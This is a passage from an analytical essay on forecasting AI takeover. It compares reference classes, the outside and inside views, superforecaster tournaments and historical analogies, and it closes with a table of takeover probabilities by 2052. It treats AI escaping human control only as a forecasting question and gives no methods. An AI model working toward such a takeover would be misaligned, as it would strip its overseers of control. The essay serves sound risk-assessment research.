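The other is to trust forecasters with good records. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this fails for rare events. One forecaster gives the true probability of every event. Another does the same, but never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster had the better score under a common scoring rule, the Brier score, and about a hundred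 million under the logarithmic score.

The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate small risks. If a forecaster gives an event no chance and it happens, the penalty is infinite. Someone unsure whether a risk is 1 percent or one in a million therefore does better to report the higher figure.

These arguments are convincing against the claim that a record of good political forecasts makes a particular takeover probability reliable, but they also count against very low figures. If no realistic record can distinguish a forecaster who overestimates tiny risks from one who doesn't, no record can support a claim that the risk is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using such probabilities in public policy, where governments owe people an explanation for limiting their freedom. But a government that ignores these probabilities still has to decide whether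 to regulate, and that decision depends on some view of how large the risk is.

### The outside view as a way to end an argument

In an essay that Freitas-Groff discusses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a different complaint, calling the outside view a "conversation-halter". He describes someone who picks a reference class, announces that the outside view beats detailed reasoning, and treats every objection as the special pleading that the outside view is supposed to correct.

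As Muehlhauser quotes him, Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for problems whose causes resemble those of earlier problems, especially where people tend to be too optimistic. He thinks it fails when the causes change, and he notes that everyone who uses it in such cases seems to choose a different reference class and get a different answer. He also finds the results too precise. For example, he doesn't think anyone knows enough to claim that the economy's next growth mode will double output in one to twelve months.

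He recommends the "weak inside view" for these cases, in which the forecaster thinks through the causes and draws loose, qualitative conclusions only where the evidence is lopsided. This may be wise, but it doesn't produce a date. Someone could conclude that AI much more capable than humans would probably be hard to control and still have no idea whether a takeover would come in 2035 or 2080.

Hanson, whose growth modes are an example of what Yudkowsky was criticising, replies that new theories are far too easy to invent, and that we should test them on problems we know well before we rely on them for the distant future. He denies claiming that one analogy is the true one, and prefers categories that a substantial community of researchers has already found useful.

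Computer chips show how each approach can do well. For decades, the speed at which a single processor could carry out steps in sequence kept doubling. A forecaster who extended the trend would have been right year after year, until it broke down in 2004. Muehlhauser presents this as a case where reasoning from physics was better, because engineers understood that heat and energy use would become a problem around then.

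A researcher working for him later checked the industry's own forecasts and found a less clear result. The forecasters had identified the obstacles well in advance and warned that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would, and the forecasters kept publishing speed targets that were much too optimistic. The industry had identified the cause of the change and still not quite forecast it, so a detailed account of how AI might take over doesn't guarantee an accurate date.

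### One name for too many methods

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo recommends that people stop using the term. He has heard it applied not only to reference classes but also to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Cotra's model of AI timelines appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20 percent of uses of the term involve a reference class, so people credit the other methods with support from experiments that never tested them.

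A later reviewer of the post disagreed, arguing that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and that this isn't a good enough reason to abandon them. In the reviewer's experience, telling people to avoid the term "outside view" had mostly made conversations worse. The reviewer's milder advice was to consider saying something more specific, which Kokotajlo thought was very sensible, though he stood by his own advice. Another reader kept the terms for a distinction that seems useful, using "outside view" for looking for patterns and "inside view" for looking for the mechanisms that produce them.

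Changing the vocabulary doesn't stop people from picking the class that gives the answer they want and calling the result "reference class forecasting". A stricter test is to ask whether the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. Kahneman's curriculum team passes, because it was about as similar to the other teams as they were to each other. An AI takeover fails the test for coups, because the plotters in Bolivia and Mauritania were all human soldiers or officials, however different their countries, while an AI system is not.

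### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

A reference class that fails that test is only an analogy. One critic of analogies in AI debates points out that people often choose them for the picture they create. A researcher compared training AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it's young but tear off your face as an adult. She could have compared it to raising a golden retriever instead. Both comparisons illustrate possible outcomes without showing how likely they are.

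People can select historical cases in this field the same way. Someone who expects a takeover can cite the Mamluks, and someone who doesn't can cite dogs, which humans have bred for thousands of years to be useful and friendly. Someone who expects small forces to win can cite Cortés, and a sceptic can cite de Soto.

The critic proposes relying on detailed arguments about AI itself, and using analogies as evidence only after searching for all the relevant cases, including those with the opposite result. Others reply that no one can observe future AI systems, so the detailed arguments also depend on judgments about what those systems will resemble. The critic expects that people will deliberately shape AI systems and that the systems will fit into human society, as a straightforward continuation of present trends. But deciding which trends will continue also requires choosing which part of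 the past to learn from.

Analogies can still serve as counterexamples, as Cortés's conquest does to the claim that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else.

### What Tetlock's evidence covers

Much of the enthusiasm for base rates comes from Tetlock's research. Freitas-Groff cites *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner, for the finding that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. In a tournament from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events for an American intelligence agency. Some received about an hour of training, which included finding comparable past cases, and their forecasts were roughly 10 percent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. The training also covered other skills, so the improvement can't all be attributed to base rates.

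Most of those questions resolved within about a year, and many concerned events with plenty of precedents, such as elections, currency movements and ceasefires. The results support starting from a base rate when there are close precedents and the question resolves soon. They don't show that the method works for an unprecedented event decades away, or which of two very different reference classes to prefer.

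Kokotajlo adds that Tetlock's evidence doesn't support the popular procedure of making some estimates with outside views and some with inside views, then weighting them by intuition.

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which Tetlock helped organise, applied the methods to AI risk. Because the outcomes would not be known until 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts. That method had worked as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. But *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that participants spent months trying to persuade one another and few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or less.

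### Several classes and a range

Muehlhauser recommends using many reference classes, weighting them by relevance and then adjusting the result for anything they leave out. He compares this to choosing a restaurant from online reviews, a friend's opinion and one's usual taste in food. A diner who has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet should adjust for that, because none of those sources reflects it. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose it.

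Choosing the classes and their weights remains a problem. In the discussion of *Multitudinous outside views*, one reader offered $100 to anyone who could solve it. Another pointed out that the number of possible classes has no clear limit and that the ones people think of first aren't a fair sample. The essay's author doubted that better weights were the answer and expected a good understanding of causes to help more. When superforecasters had to predict share prices, some built models from past prices. The author did much better by using option prices, which reflect how far traders expect a share to move.

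No equivalent of an options market exists for AI takeover, but a forecaster can follow Freitas-Groff in treating reference classes as the start of a discussion and reporting the range of results. He thinks reference classes are useful even when people dispute them, because some are more plausible than others and the dispute at least shows which ones a high or low forecast depends on.

His eventual figures fit q better than his fifty-year figures, which already include an allowance for delay. He expects existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between the chance of extinction and AI's share of resources. The table uses these two figures as the low and high values of q, and combines them with a two-year delay and the expert panel's overall dates, which give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050.

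| Source of q | Kind of mean | q | Chance of takeover by 2052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction estimates | Geometric | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| Extinction estimates | Arithmetic | 5% | 2% |
| Share of resources | Geometric | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Share of resources | Arithmetic | 33% | 13% |

The highest result is about 250 times the lowest, even though every row uses the same AGI dates, delay and author's reference classes. With a thirty-year delay, every result by 2052 would be zero, because AGI would have had to arrive by 2022. The high values of q are the least reliable, because AI could hold a third of all resources while humans still decided what it did with them.
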